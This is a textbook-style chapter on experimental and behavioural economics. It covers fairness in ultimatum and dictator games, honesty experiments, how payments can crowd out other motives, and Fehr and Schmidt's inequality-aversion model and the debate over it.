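These estimates are rough because they come from only 17 firms, but it would be hard to argue that the owners had been pursuing a goal other than profit. IPA reports that managers had often never heard of the less common practices and did not believe that the common ones would raise profits. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues add in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) that competition had not forced the badly managed firms to close. Better firms could not easily expand and take customers from them because the better firms' managers had too little time to run more plants.

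In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received the extra help had dropped about half of the practices they adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but they were still much better managed than the others. Many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms, even though every firm had received the consultants' recommendations at the start.

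## Which motives depend on more than final payments?

A shareholder who votes for the cleaner method of production gives up profit because she cares how other people fare. People who share money in the dictator game or reject offers in the ultimatum game may have similar reasons. An economist could try to describe all these motives with a utility function *U*(own money, others' money), which might represent selfishness, generosity, spite or aversion to inequality. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, call such preferences outcome-based and agree that these preferences explain giving, rejection and cooperation in the standard experiments well.

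But every function of this kind gives the same value to two outcomes if each player receives the same payment in both. Experimenters can therefore test all such functions at once by keeping the payments fixed and changing something else, such as what a player could have done instead. If people's choices then change by more than chance would explain, no function of the payments alone describes those choices.

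### The offer the proposer passed up

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, ran this test with four small ultimatum games. In each game the proposer could offer an 8/2 split, which gave him 8 and the responder 2. In three of the games he could instead offer a different split, which was 5/5 in one, 2/8 in another and 10/0 in the third. In the fourth game he had to offer 8/2. A responder who receives the 8/2 offer faces the same decision in all four games.

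*Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) repeated the four games with 50 students in Sydney. *Reciprocity models revisited* (Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer, 2024) ran similar games with 427 responders in Hamburg, but replaced 2/8 and 10/0 with 3/7 and 9/1. The table shows the percentage of responders who rejected 8/2.

| Proposer's alternative to 8/2 | Falk and colleagues | Güney and Newell | Hinz and colleagues |
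|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 44 | 60 | 57 |
| 2/8 (Hamburg: 3/7) | 27 | 42 | 48 |
| None | 18 | 14 | 35 |
| 10/0 (Hamburg: 9/1) | 9 | 18 | 32 |

Each Sydney student answered all four games, so at least 42 per cent of the students rejected 8/2 when the alternative was an equal split but accepted it when the alternative was 10/0. If these students' utility depended only on final payments, *U*(2, 8) would have to be both lower and higher than *U*(0, 0).

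Rejection rates vary a good deal between experiments. In Hamburg, the experimenters paid about one responder in ten, and for only one of twelve games, so rejecting 2 units cost a responder about 3 euro cents on average. That low cost may be why so many rejected an offer the proposer couldn't avoid. It doesn't explain why rejections rose by 22 percentage points when the proposer could have offered an equal split, because rejecting cost the same in both games.

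This is a practical problem for anyone who solves the responder's decision separately and then works backwards. Suppose an economist studies only the game with no alternative, finds that 18 per cent of responders reject 8/2, and uses this figure to predict what a risk-neutral proposer will do when he can also offer an equal split. She calculates that offering 8/2 would bring him 0.82 × 8 = 6.56 on average, which is more than the 5 he would keep from an equal split, so she predicts that he will offer 8/2. But once an equal split is available, 44 per cent of responders reject 8/2, and it brings him only 0.56 × 8 = 4.48 on average. A proposer who knows this and expects everyone to accept an equal split will offer one even if he cares only about money. In the experiment by Falk and his colleagues, 69 per cent of proposers offered the equal split.

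A responder who rejects 8/2 may be punishing the proposer for a mean intention. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students to rate the kindness of offers from −100 to +100. An 8/2 offer averaged −72 when the proposer could have chosen any division, −32 when he had no choice, and −9 when all his other options were worse for the responder.

The responder may instead be comparing the offer with the fairest split available. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed that the feasible split closest to equality sets the standard. By that standard, 8/2 is fair when the alternative is 10/0 and unfair when the alternative is 5/5, whatever the proposer intended.

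In *Fairness in bargaining*, Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005) compared games with the same set of possible payments to test whether responders care only about how the money is divided. In one game, a proposer divided 10 dollars between himself and a responder, and if she refused, a third person got the 10 dollars. In another, he divided the money between the responder and the third person, and if she refused, he got the 10 dollars himself. In both games, a responder who was offered 2 dollars could accept and leave 8 for one of the others, or refuse and leave 10 for one of them. Responders refused low offers less often when the proposer would have received the 10 dollars. They seem to have also cared about who made the offer.

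Intentions don't explain every refusal either. In one three-player version, the proposer divided the money between the other two and got nothing himself. A refusal left all three with nothing, so it could not punish him, yet some responders still refused low offers. Güney and Newell also removed the proposer's choice between the two splits. Rejections of 8/2 then fell to 37 per cent when the other possible split was equal, but this was still higher than the 15 per cent when the other split was 10/0. *Testing Theories of Fairness* likewise concludes that models based only on intentions, or only on the distribution of money, do not fit the data.

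Responses to an offer also depend on which alternatives the proposer had besides an equal split. When Hinz and colleagues added 9/1 and 10/0 to a choice between 8/2 and an equal split, rejections of 8/2 fell from 57 to 50 per cent. When they added 7/3 and 6/4 instead, making 8/2 the lowest offer available, rejections rose to 62 per cent.

### Options that people leave unused

Dictators' choices also depend on options they don't choose. John List (2007) gave dictators 10 dollars and recipients 5. Capraro and colleagues report that when dictators could give up to 5 dollars, about 70 per cent gave something, and the most common gift was 2.50, which left both people with 7.50. When dictators could also take 1 dollar from the recipient, only 20 per cent did, but the cluster of gifts at 2.50 disappeared and most choices centred on giving nothing.

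The option to take seems to have affected even people who did not use it. Some who would have given 2.50 in the original version apparently gave nothing when they could also take, although giving 2.50 and giving nothing were possible in both versions and paid the same. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) and Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern. Bardsley suspected that some giving is an artefact of the experiment, because a person who receives money and can only keep it or give it away may conclude that she is supposed to give.

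Some dictators give up money to avoid deciding whether to share. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) let people with 10 dollars leave with 9 instead, and the recipient then got nothing and never heard about the game. A selfish person would rather stay and keep all 10, while a generous or inequality-averse person would rather stay, keep 9 and give 1. Yet some people left with 9 dollars, perhaps because they wanted neither to share nor to disappoint someone who knew they could have shared.

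*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) attributes these results to people's views of what is right in each situation. Part of its evidence is an experiment in which Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) paid subjects for correctly guessing how other subjects would rate various actions. Subjects expected much less disapproval for keeping everything when taking was possible than when it was not. They also expected less disapproval for leaving the game than for staying and keeping everything. On this view, keeping 10 dollars is a different act when taking an eleventh is possible, just as taking the last apple in Sen's example differs from taking one of two.

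### Lies and lost wallets

A person who dislikes lying may turn down money that she would take if she didn't have to lie for it. Uri Gneezy (2005) tested this with two players, a sender and a receiver. Only the sender knew what each of two options paid. She told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn him more, and he then chose one. In a separate experiment, players called dictators chose directly between the same pairs of payments. Gneezy carried out their choices only 80 per cent of the time, to match the chance that a receiver would follow the sender's message.

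| Gain to the liar | Loss to the receiver | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose the same payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In each case, far fewer people were willing to lie for the better payment than to choose it openly. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik (2009) found that the number of liars was always about half the number of dictators who took the money (between 40 and 58 per cent), so the results are consistent with a population in which some people never lie and the others lie whenever they prefer the outcome. Capraro and Perc add that a significant share of senders told the truth even when a lie would have earned both players the same extra amount, although selfish, generous and inequality-averse people should all have lied.

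A sender may also tell the truth because she expects the receiver not to believe her. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013) avoided this complication by having subjects roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. Nobody could check an individual report, so a money-maximiser would always report a 5, but only about 35 per cent of subjects did. About 16.7 per cent should have rolled a 6, and 6.4 per cent reported one, so about 38 per cent of those who rolled a 6 reported it and earned nothing.

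Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes made little difference. Abeler and his colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The wish to look honest would explain why 27 per cent of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's subjects reported a 4, more than chance would produce. Some probably lied but avoided the most suspicious number.

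Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested honesty in 355 cities in 40 countries. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions, saying they had found them in the street. Each wallet was transparent and held business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Employees contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets with no money and 51 per cent of those with about 13 dollars. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried about 94 dollars, employees contacted the owner of 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger.

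A money-maximiser has more reason to keep a wallet when it holds more money. So does a moderately generous person who values a stranger's dollar at less than her own. If she values it at 40 cents, returning 94 dollars costs her 94 dollars and gives her only 37.60 dollars' worth of satisfaction, a net loss of 56.40 dollars. For a wallet with 13 dollars, the net loss is about 8 dollars. Cohn and his colleagues suggest instead that keeping more money feels more like stealing, and people they surveyed said it did. The employees were also more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which was valuable only to its owner.

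Whether employees emailed the owner is an imperfect measure of honesty. Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in China and found that many employees who did not email had kept the wallet safe. This casts doubt on the original ranking of countries, but less on the comparison between wallets with and without money, since employees in the same country received both.

### What an action is called

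*Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers changed only the wording. In the best known, by Varda Liberman and colleagues (2004), people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

That result could arise without the name changing what people want, because a conditional cooperator may expect a more cooperative partner in a "Community Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that the effect of a similar name disappeared when the players moved in turn or when only one player had a choice to make. They concluded that the name changed what players expected of each other rather than their preferences.

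A responder in the ultimatum game doesn't need to guess what the proposer will do, so her choices are better evidence of her motives. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that responders were more willing to turn down a low offer when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Subjects also judged the two descriptions differently on moral grounds. Valerio Capraro and David Rand (2018) asked people to choose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. People were more likely to choose the equal division when it was labelled "more fair", and the unequal one when it was labelled "more generous".

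Changing the wording doesn't always have an effect. Capraro and colleagues report that describing the dictator's decision as taking money from the recipient, instead of giving it, made dictators more generous in some experiments but not in others. Capraro also cites studies in which reminders of moral norms failed to make people more honest, and one in which they made people more self-serving. Economists can therefore expect morally loaded words to matter sometimes, but can't yet reliably predict which words will matter or by how much.

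### Payments that weaken other motives

If people also act from duty or consideration, a payment may affect those motives as well as their income. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini's study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The fine was small, since a month of day care cost about 1,400 shekels. Late arrivals in the six centres rose over the next few weeks to almost twice their earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine about three months later, late arrivals stayed high.

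One common explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that parents treated the fine as a price for the teacher's extra time. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping her waiting now felt that they had paid. Gneezy and Rustichini also stress what parents learned from the fine, which could explain the result without any moral motive. The original agreement specified no penalty, so parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their place. Once they learned that being late cost only 10 shekels, even parents who cared only about money and convenience had reason to come late more often.

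A simple model shows when a payment backfires by weakening another motive. Suppose a person chooses an effort *e* and receives a payment *p* for each unit. She also gets a satisfaction worth *m*(*p*) from each unit, which may depend on the payment, and effort costs her *e*²/2. Her utility is

*pe* + *m*(*p*)*e* − *e*²/2,

which is highest when *e* = *p* + *m*(*p*). If the payment leaves *m* unchanged, each extra dollar raises effort by one unit. A larger payment lowers effort only if *m* falls by more than a dollar for each dollar of extra pay.

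In the table, *m* starts at 6 and falls by 2 for each extra dollar until nothing is left of it.

| Payment | Other motive | Effort | Effort if the other motive stayed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Effort falls until the payment reaches 3 dollars and then rises, but any payment below 6 dollars produces less effort than no payment. If *m* fell by only 50 cents for each dollar, effort would rise throughout that range, but only half as fast as it would if *m* didn't change. So an employer who finds that pay raises effort can't conclude that pay left other motives intact.

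Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern in another experiment, published in 2000, in which students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received nothing extra for correct answers got 28.4 right on average. Those who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged only 23.1, while those who received 1 shekel averaged 34.7 and those who received 3 shekels averaged 34.1.

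Later reviews suggest that payments often change other motives but less often reduce the behaviour they are meant to encourage. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) surveyed 50 experiments on incentives to contribute to the common good or help others. The incentives commonly weakened people's other motives and, in fewer cases, strengthened them. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) analysed 128 psychological experiments and found that people who had expected a reward for an interesting task were less inclined to continue it once the rewards stopped. This suggests that rewards weakened their motivation, but does not show that they did less while the reward was on offer.

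Rewards have usually increased blood donation, the classic case in which critics expected payment to backfire. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would drive away people who give out of goodwill. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field evidence on 19 rewards, such as gift cards and time off work, and found that 18 increased donations. Some donors may still have felt less generous, even where total donations rose.

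Fines for late parents don't always fail. A French city that introduced them did not see the increase in lateness that Haifa had. It had consulted parents beforehand and explained that the fine was needed because lateness caused trouble for staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the city did all of this at once, we can't tell whether the larger penalties or the appeal to consideration kept parents on time.

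## Can a richer utility function repair the predictions?

Economists can add fairness, honesty or kindness to the utility function and keep the rest of game theory, including maximisation and equilibrium. The new function can predict behaviour only if it is simple enough to write down in advance and use unchanged in many games.

Fehr and Schmidt made the best-known attempt in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They wanted a single utility function that could explain why people divide money fairly evenly in the ultimatum game but accept very unequal divisions in competitive markets.

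### A price on being behind or ahead

Suppose one person receives *x* and another receives *y*. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, the first person's utility is

*x* − *α*(*y* − *x*) if she has less, and *x* − *β*(*x* − *y*) if she has more.

The number *α* measures how much she dislikes being behind, and *β* how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than *α*. Someone who is ahead and has a *β* of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, because the gift costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2. If *β* were 1, she would be willing to burn a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They put no upper limit on *α*. With an *α* of 4, a person who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other person at least $1.25. With more than two players, she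 compares herself with each of the others and averages the gaps.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share *s* of the sum leaves the proposer with 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*) to her, and rejecting is worth 0, because both then get nothing. She is indifferent when

*s* = *α*/(1 + 2*α*),

and she rejects anything smaller.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of *α* and *β* from 40 articles. The average was 0.467 for *α* and 0.331 for *β*. There is a 95 per cent probability that the true value for *α* lies between 0.302 and 0.642. A responder with the average *α* has a threshold of 0.467/1.934, or 24 per cent, so she rejects 10 dollars out of 100 and accepts 25. The ends of the range for *α* give thresholds of 19 and 28 per cent.

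The estimates also depend on the task. When people chose between divisions of money, *α* averaged 0.24, which implies a threshold of 16 per cent. When they played games in which others also made choices, it averaged 0.83, which implies 31 per cent. Nunnari and Pozzi think the estimates from games include a wish to retaliate as well as a dislike of inequality. If so, an economist can't measure *α* in one kind of task and expect it to hold in the other.

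Anyone using these estimates also has to check how a paper defines *α*. Fehr and Charness write the utility of a person who is behind as (1 − *α*)*x* + *αy*, where *α* is the weight on the other person's money. This is the same function with the sign of *α* reversed, so an *α* of 0.467 becomes −0.467. Putting −0.467 into the threshold formula gives about −7, which is meaningless as a share. A reader who took 0.467 as a weight would mistake someone who resents a richer person for someone who is generous to him.

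An average also hides differences between people. To check their theory against the experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *α* is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for 10 per cent. The smallest offers these groups accept are 0, 25, 33 and 44 per cent of the sum. They assumed that *β* is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent. A selfish proposer who knows the distribution of *α* offers a third of the sum. Nine responders in ten accept it, so he keeps 60 per cent on average, compared with 56 per cent if he offers enough for everyone to accept. A proposer with a *β* of 0.25 very slightly prefers to offer 44 per cent, and one with a *β* of 0.6 offers half.

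The average offer is then 43 per cent, close to the 40 per cent in real experiments. This match is not very impressive, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the distribution to fit ultimatum experiments. The same distribution does worse on rejections. Responders in the model only ever reject offers of a third, so they reject 3 per cent of all offers, whereas real responders reject about 16 per cent.

Some findings don't fit the function whatever values its parameters take. The threshold for rejecting an offer is always below half the sum, so the function can't explain why some Au and Gnau responders refused more than half. In the dictator game, it predicts that a person with a *β* below 0.5 keeps everything and a person with a *β* above 0.5 gives exactly half, but many people give something in between.

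### Why inequality-averse people bid like selfish ones

The function does better at explaining why competition produces such unequal results. Suppose two proposers compete to divide 100 dollars with one responder, who can accept or reject only the higher offer, *s*. Assume *s* is at least 50.

The losing proposer gets nothing, while the other two people share 100 dollars. The average gap between him and them is 50 dollars, so his utility is −50*α*, whatever *s* is. The winner gets 100 − *s*. He is behind the responder by 2*s* − 100 and ahead of the loser by 100 − *s*, so his utility is

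(100 − *s*) − (*α*/2)(2*s* − 100) − (*β*/2)(100 − *s*).

Subtracting the loser's utility shows how much better it is to win:

(100 − *s*)(1 + *α* − *β*/2).

This is positive whenever *s* is below 100. If both proposers offer the same amount, each can therefore gain by offering slightly more, and they stop only when both offer the whole 100 dollars. Offers below 50 can't last either, because a proposer can do better by raising his. With the average *α* and *β*, the second bracket is 1.30, so at an offer of 90 dollars, winning is worth 13 to a proposer with these values and only 10 to a selfish one. Dislike of inequality gives him a stronger reason to outbid his rival, because he will be behind the responder if he wins but behind both the responder and his rival if he loses.

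Fehr and Schmidt proved that the responder gets everything for any number of competing proposers and any values of *α* and *β* within their limits. This happens because no proposer can prevent the inequality by himself. Fehr and Schmidt suggest changing the rules so that the responder can choose any offer and the winning proposer can then withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing. A selfish proposer would never withdraw an offer that left him some money. A proposer with the average *α* and *β* would withdraw any offer above about 82 dollars, so a responder who knew this would not choose a higher one. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that fairness should matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, because a worker who has accepted a low wage can still reduce the employer's profit by working less.

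Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, found a general condition under which social preferences leave behaviour in competitive markets unchanged. The condition, a form of separability, is that how a person ranks the things she could buy for herself must not depend on what other people have. Someone who worries about poverty can meet it, since her worry need not change how she divides her own spending between food and clothes, but someone who wants a bigger car than her neighbour's does not. If everyone's preferences are separable, people in a competitive equilibrium buy and sell as if they cared only about their own consumption, so nobody can tell from market behaviour whether they care about others.

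The equilibrium may still be worse for them than it would be for selfish people. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that the usual theorem that competitive equilibria are efficient generally fails. Suppose a hundred rich people each value an extra dollar for one poor person at 5 cents of their own. None will give a dollar alone. If each paid a dollar in tax, the poor person would receive 100 dollars, worth 5 dollars to each taxpayer, so everyone would gain. An economist who assumed selfishness could predict the prices correctly but wrongly conclude that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

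The result also has limits. Heidhues and Riedel found in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (2007) that when the future is uncertain, people with social preferences typically do not act as if they were selfish. When there are public goods, social preferences also affect what people buy and the resulting equilibrium.

### Other candidates

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a function in which people care about the total amount of money and about whoever has least. A person puts a weight of 1 − *λ* on her own money and *λ* on the welfare of the group. Within the group's welfare, she puts a weight of *δ* on the smallest payment and 1 − *δ* on the total. With two people, her utility when she has less than the other person simplifies to

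*x* + *λ*(1 − *δ*)*y*.

In the choice described earlier, half the students chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. Someone with Charness and Rabin's function makes that choice if *λ*(1 − *δ*) is more than 25/350, or about 0.07. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function nobody should, because the chooser loses money and falls behind as well. But someone with Charness and Rabin's function never rejects a positive offer in the ultimatum game, because she always values the proposer's money as well as her own. To explain rejections, Charness and Rabin have to add a term that lets people stop caring about those who have misbehaved.

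Neither function can explain why responders reject an 8/2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5/5. In a theory that Rabin published in 1993, people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. What a person believes about the other player then becomes part of her payoff. For a simple version, take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 14 pounds each if both cooperate and 10 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 7 and the other gets 17. Count cooperating as a kindness of +1 and defecting as −1, and let each player's utility be

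money + *k* × (own kindness) × (the other's expected kindness).

A player who expects cooperation gets 14 + *k* from cooperating and 17 − *k* from defecting, so she cooperates if *k* is more than 1.5. A player who expects defection gets 7 − *k* from cooperating and 10 + *k* from defecting, so she defects. If *k* is 2, the same two people with the same tastes can therefore end up in either of two equilibria, one friendly and one hostile.

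In other games, a player must also guess what the other player expected her to do, because that affects whether his move was kind. An economist can't fill in the payoff table without knowing these beliefs. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out for this reason. They added that Rabin's theory covers only games in which two players choose simultaneously, so they could not apply it to markets or common funds.

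The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull suggested a different motive: people give some weight, *κ*, to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) adds this motive to Fehr and Schmidt's function and applies the result to the ultimatum game. Each player chooses an offer and a rejection threshold before learning which role she will have. If she set her threshold above her own offer and everyone made the same choices, they would all reject each other's offers and get nothing. The moral motive therefore discourages her from demanding more than she would offer.

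It doesn't make her reject anything by itself. Suppose that utility is linear in money and that her offer is at least as high as her threshold. If everyone copied her, they would accept every offer and average half the sum, so small changes in her threshold make no difference to the moral term. Accepting a share *s* is then worth (1 − *κ*)*s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*) more than rejecting it, and her threshold is

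*α*/(1 − *κ* + 2*α*).

If *α* is zero, the threshold is zero for any *κ* below 1. With the average *α*, raising *κ* from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 24 to 33 per cent. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove more generally that people reject positive offers if and only if they have some spite, and that morality amplifies this effect when spite is small. By spite they mean a positive *α*, so the result does not distinguish people who want to hurt the proposer from people who dislike being behind.

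In the linear case, morality raises the threshold because *κ* reduces the weight on the responder's own money but not the weight on the gap. If it reduced both equally, the threshold would stay at 24 per cent. This effect therefore needs separate evidence. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite two experiments in which people who scored higher on measures of morality also had higher thresholds.

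Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also used data from an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Alger to estimate three types of people. Two types reject low offers. In a dictator game, one would give nothing and the other a substantial share, which fits earlier evidence that both generous and ungenerous people punish. But the predicted rejection thresholds are well below those in earlier experiments, so they treat the comparison as mainly qualitative.

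Their analysis also drops the original programme's assumption that players' beliefs are correct, though it still assumes that players maximise utility given those beliefs. In the Nash equilibria of their game, nobody rejects an offer, so they needed mistaken beliefs to explain the rejections.

### The same people in four games

If *α* and *β* describe a person's tastes, they should predict that person's choices in games other than those used to measure them. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested this with 72 students, 61 of whom made choices consistent enough to analyse. They calculated each student's *α* from the lowest offer the student would accept in an ultimatum game. To find *β*, they asked each student to choose between getting 20 pounds while another student got nothing, and both getting the same amount, which rose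 from 0 to 20 pounds. Someone who switches to the equal payments at about 12 pounds has a *β* of 1 − 12/20, or 0.4.

They then used these numbers to predict other decisions by the same students. In one game, two players could pay into a common fund that returned 70 pence to each player for every pound contributed. Contributing a pound costs a player 30 pence and reduces her lead by a pound, so nobody with a *β* below 0.3 should contribute.

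The table compares the predictions with what the students did. The prisoner's dilemma is the one with payments of 14, 10, 17 and 7 pounds, except that one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The prediction for the first mover assumes that students know how *β* varies among them.

| Decision | Who is predicted to do it | Number predicted | Number who did it | Share of predicted students who did it | Share of other students who did it |
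|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | *β* above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute to the common fund | *β* above 0.3, if they expect others to contribute | 41 | 44 | 76% | 65% |
| Cooperate as first mover | *α* below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Cooperate after the first mover has | *β* above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

For the first three decisions, the predicted and actual numbers of students making each choice were close enough that chance could explain the difference. But the predictions were largely wrong about which students would make it. Students predicted to cooperate as first movers did so no more often than the others, and 13 of the 20 students predicted never to contribute to the fund did contribute. In the last decision, far fewer students cooperated than predicted, but *β* gave some indication of which ones would.

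Blanco and colleagues could have missed a weak relationship, because they had only 61 students and one decision from each student in each role. But they did find that students who returned a first mover's cooperation also tended to contribute more to the fund and make higher offers in the ultimatum game, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.49. Twenty of the 61 behaved consistently across these games, nine as cooperators and eleven as non-cooperators. So people seem to have fairly stable social habits that *α* and *β* don't capture.

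The assumed relation between *α* and *β* also fitted the data poorly. For 23 of the 61 students, *β* was larger than *α*, and the correlation between them was −0.03. Nunnari and Pozzi likewise found almost no correlation across studies, and *α* was larger in only about 40 per cent of the studies' pairs of estimates. Blanco and colleagues suspect that the function works for groups because it captures the effects of different motives in different games. If so, fitting it to one game will not help much in predicting another, unless the economist already knows that the same motives matter in both.

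### Fitting and predicting

The choice of numbers also led to an unusually bitter dispute. Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, argued that Fehr and Schmidt had in mind the results they wanted to explain when they chose their distribution of *α* and *β*.

His main example is the *β* of 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt gave to 40 per cent of people. The ultimatum experiments show only that people who willingly offer half have a *β* of at least 0.5. But Fehr and Schmidt also wanted to explain why people contribute to a common fund when they can punish one another. In that experiment, a player who contributed a token lost 0.6 and reduced her lead by 1, so their explanation works only if some people have a *β* of at least 0.6. Their explanation of a market with competing responders requires a *β* below 0.83, and 0.6 satisfies both conditions.

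The explanation of punishment also needs people with both a high *α* and a high *β*, because they must resent free riders enough to pay to punish them. Fehr and Schmidt linked the two parameters later, although their ultimatum data did not show which *α* went with which *β*. Shaked concluded that they had found numbers compatible with several experiments but had not explained the results. Even then, the numbers implied that almost nobody would contribute to a common fund without punishment, whereas about 27 per cent of subjects did.

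Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics: Where next?*, used the theory as a case study in how experimental economists should raise their standards. Fehr and Schmidt (2009) had already answered a draft of that paper in *On Inequity Aversion*. They said that they had called their comparison a first and "rather crude" test, and had never claimed that the ultimatum data identified a unique distribution. They also pointed out that most of their original paper consists of theorems, and that the theorem about competing proposers holds for every distribution. An experiment in which competing proposers kept a good share of the money would therefore count against the theory.

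They then make the same criticism of Binmore and Shaked, who prefer to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory. With money payoffs, any division of the sum is a Nash equilibrium in both the ultimatum game and the market with competing proposers. A theory based on norms can therefore fit any of these divisions after the event, unless it specifies in advance which norm applies.

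Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended inequality aversion, citing a large body of experiments. Binmore and Shaked write in their rejoinder that social preferences and norms are real and that economists have neglected them for too long, but that Fehr and Schmidt's data do not support their claims for inequality aversion.

Shaked's criticism is right about the chosen numbers, because an economist who picks *β* after seeing the results of an experiment can't count those results as successful predictions. The criticism has much less force against the theorem about competition, which doesn't depend on the numbers and explains a result that had seemed to show that people were selfish. To settle whether the numbers mean anything, economists need to measure them in one game and use them to predict behaviour in another, as in the experiment with four games. According to an earlier draft by Blanco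 and colleagues, Fehr and Schmidt had called this "one of the most interesting tests of our theory".

### What the richer function costs

The model of a risk-neutral player who wants only money has no parameters to estimate. Fehr and Schmidt's function has two for each person, and the modeller must also decide whom each person compares herself with. For example, competing responders who compare themselves only with the proposer are willing to reject higher offers than those who also compare themselves with each other.

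Players also can't see one another's *α* and *β*, so they have to guess them, and wrong guesses can make a prediction fail even when the function is right. Blanco and colleagues calculated what the function predicted if their students had known how *α* and *β* varied among them. Everyone would have offered half in the ultimatum game, and nobody would have contributed to the common fund. In fact, about half the students offered less, and 44 of the 61 contributed. An economist can't tell from this whether the function is wrong or the students had mistaken beliefs about each other.

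A richer utility function can also add equilibria. When one proposer makes an offer to two competing responders, and all three have the average *α* and *β*, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing, as he would if everyone were selfish. But each responder is also willing to reject a low offer if the other does, so any offer up to 18 per cent can be an equilibrium. With ten responders, the limit falls to 6 per cent, and a single responder with an *α* of zero removes all these extra equilibria. When players contribute to a common fund and can punish one another, and enough of them dislike inequality, any equal contribution from nothing to everything can be an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt cited this in their own defence because it lets the theory fit experiments with both high and low contributions, but it also means that the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

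Inequality aversion means that utility is no longer transferable. When the richer of two people with the average *α* and *β* gives the other a dollar, his utility falls by only 0.34, because the gift narrows a gap he dislikes, while the other's rises by 1.93. If two such people split 100 dollars equally, their total utility is 100, but if they split it 90/10, the total is only 36. Because the total depends on the split, economists can no longer calculate the core or the Shapley value from a single total for each group. Inequality aversion also changes bidding in second-price auctions. A bidder who expects to lose and minds her rival's gain has a reason to bid more than the item is worth to her, because her bid sets the price her rival pays.
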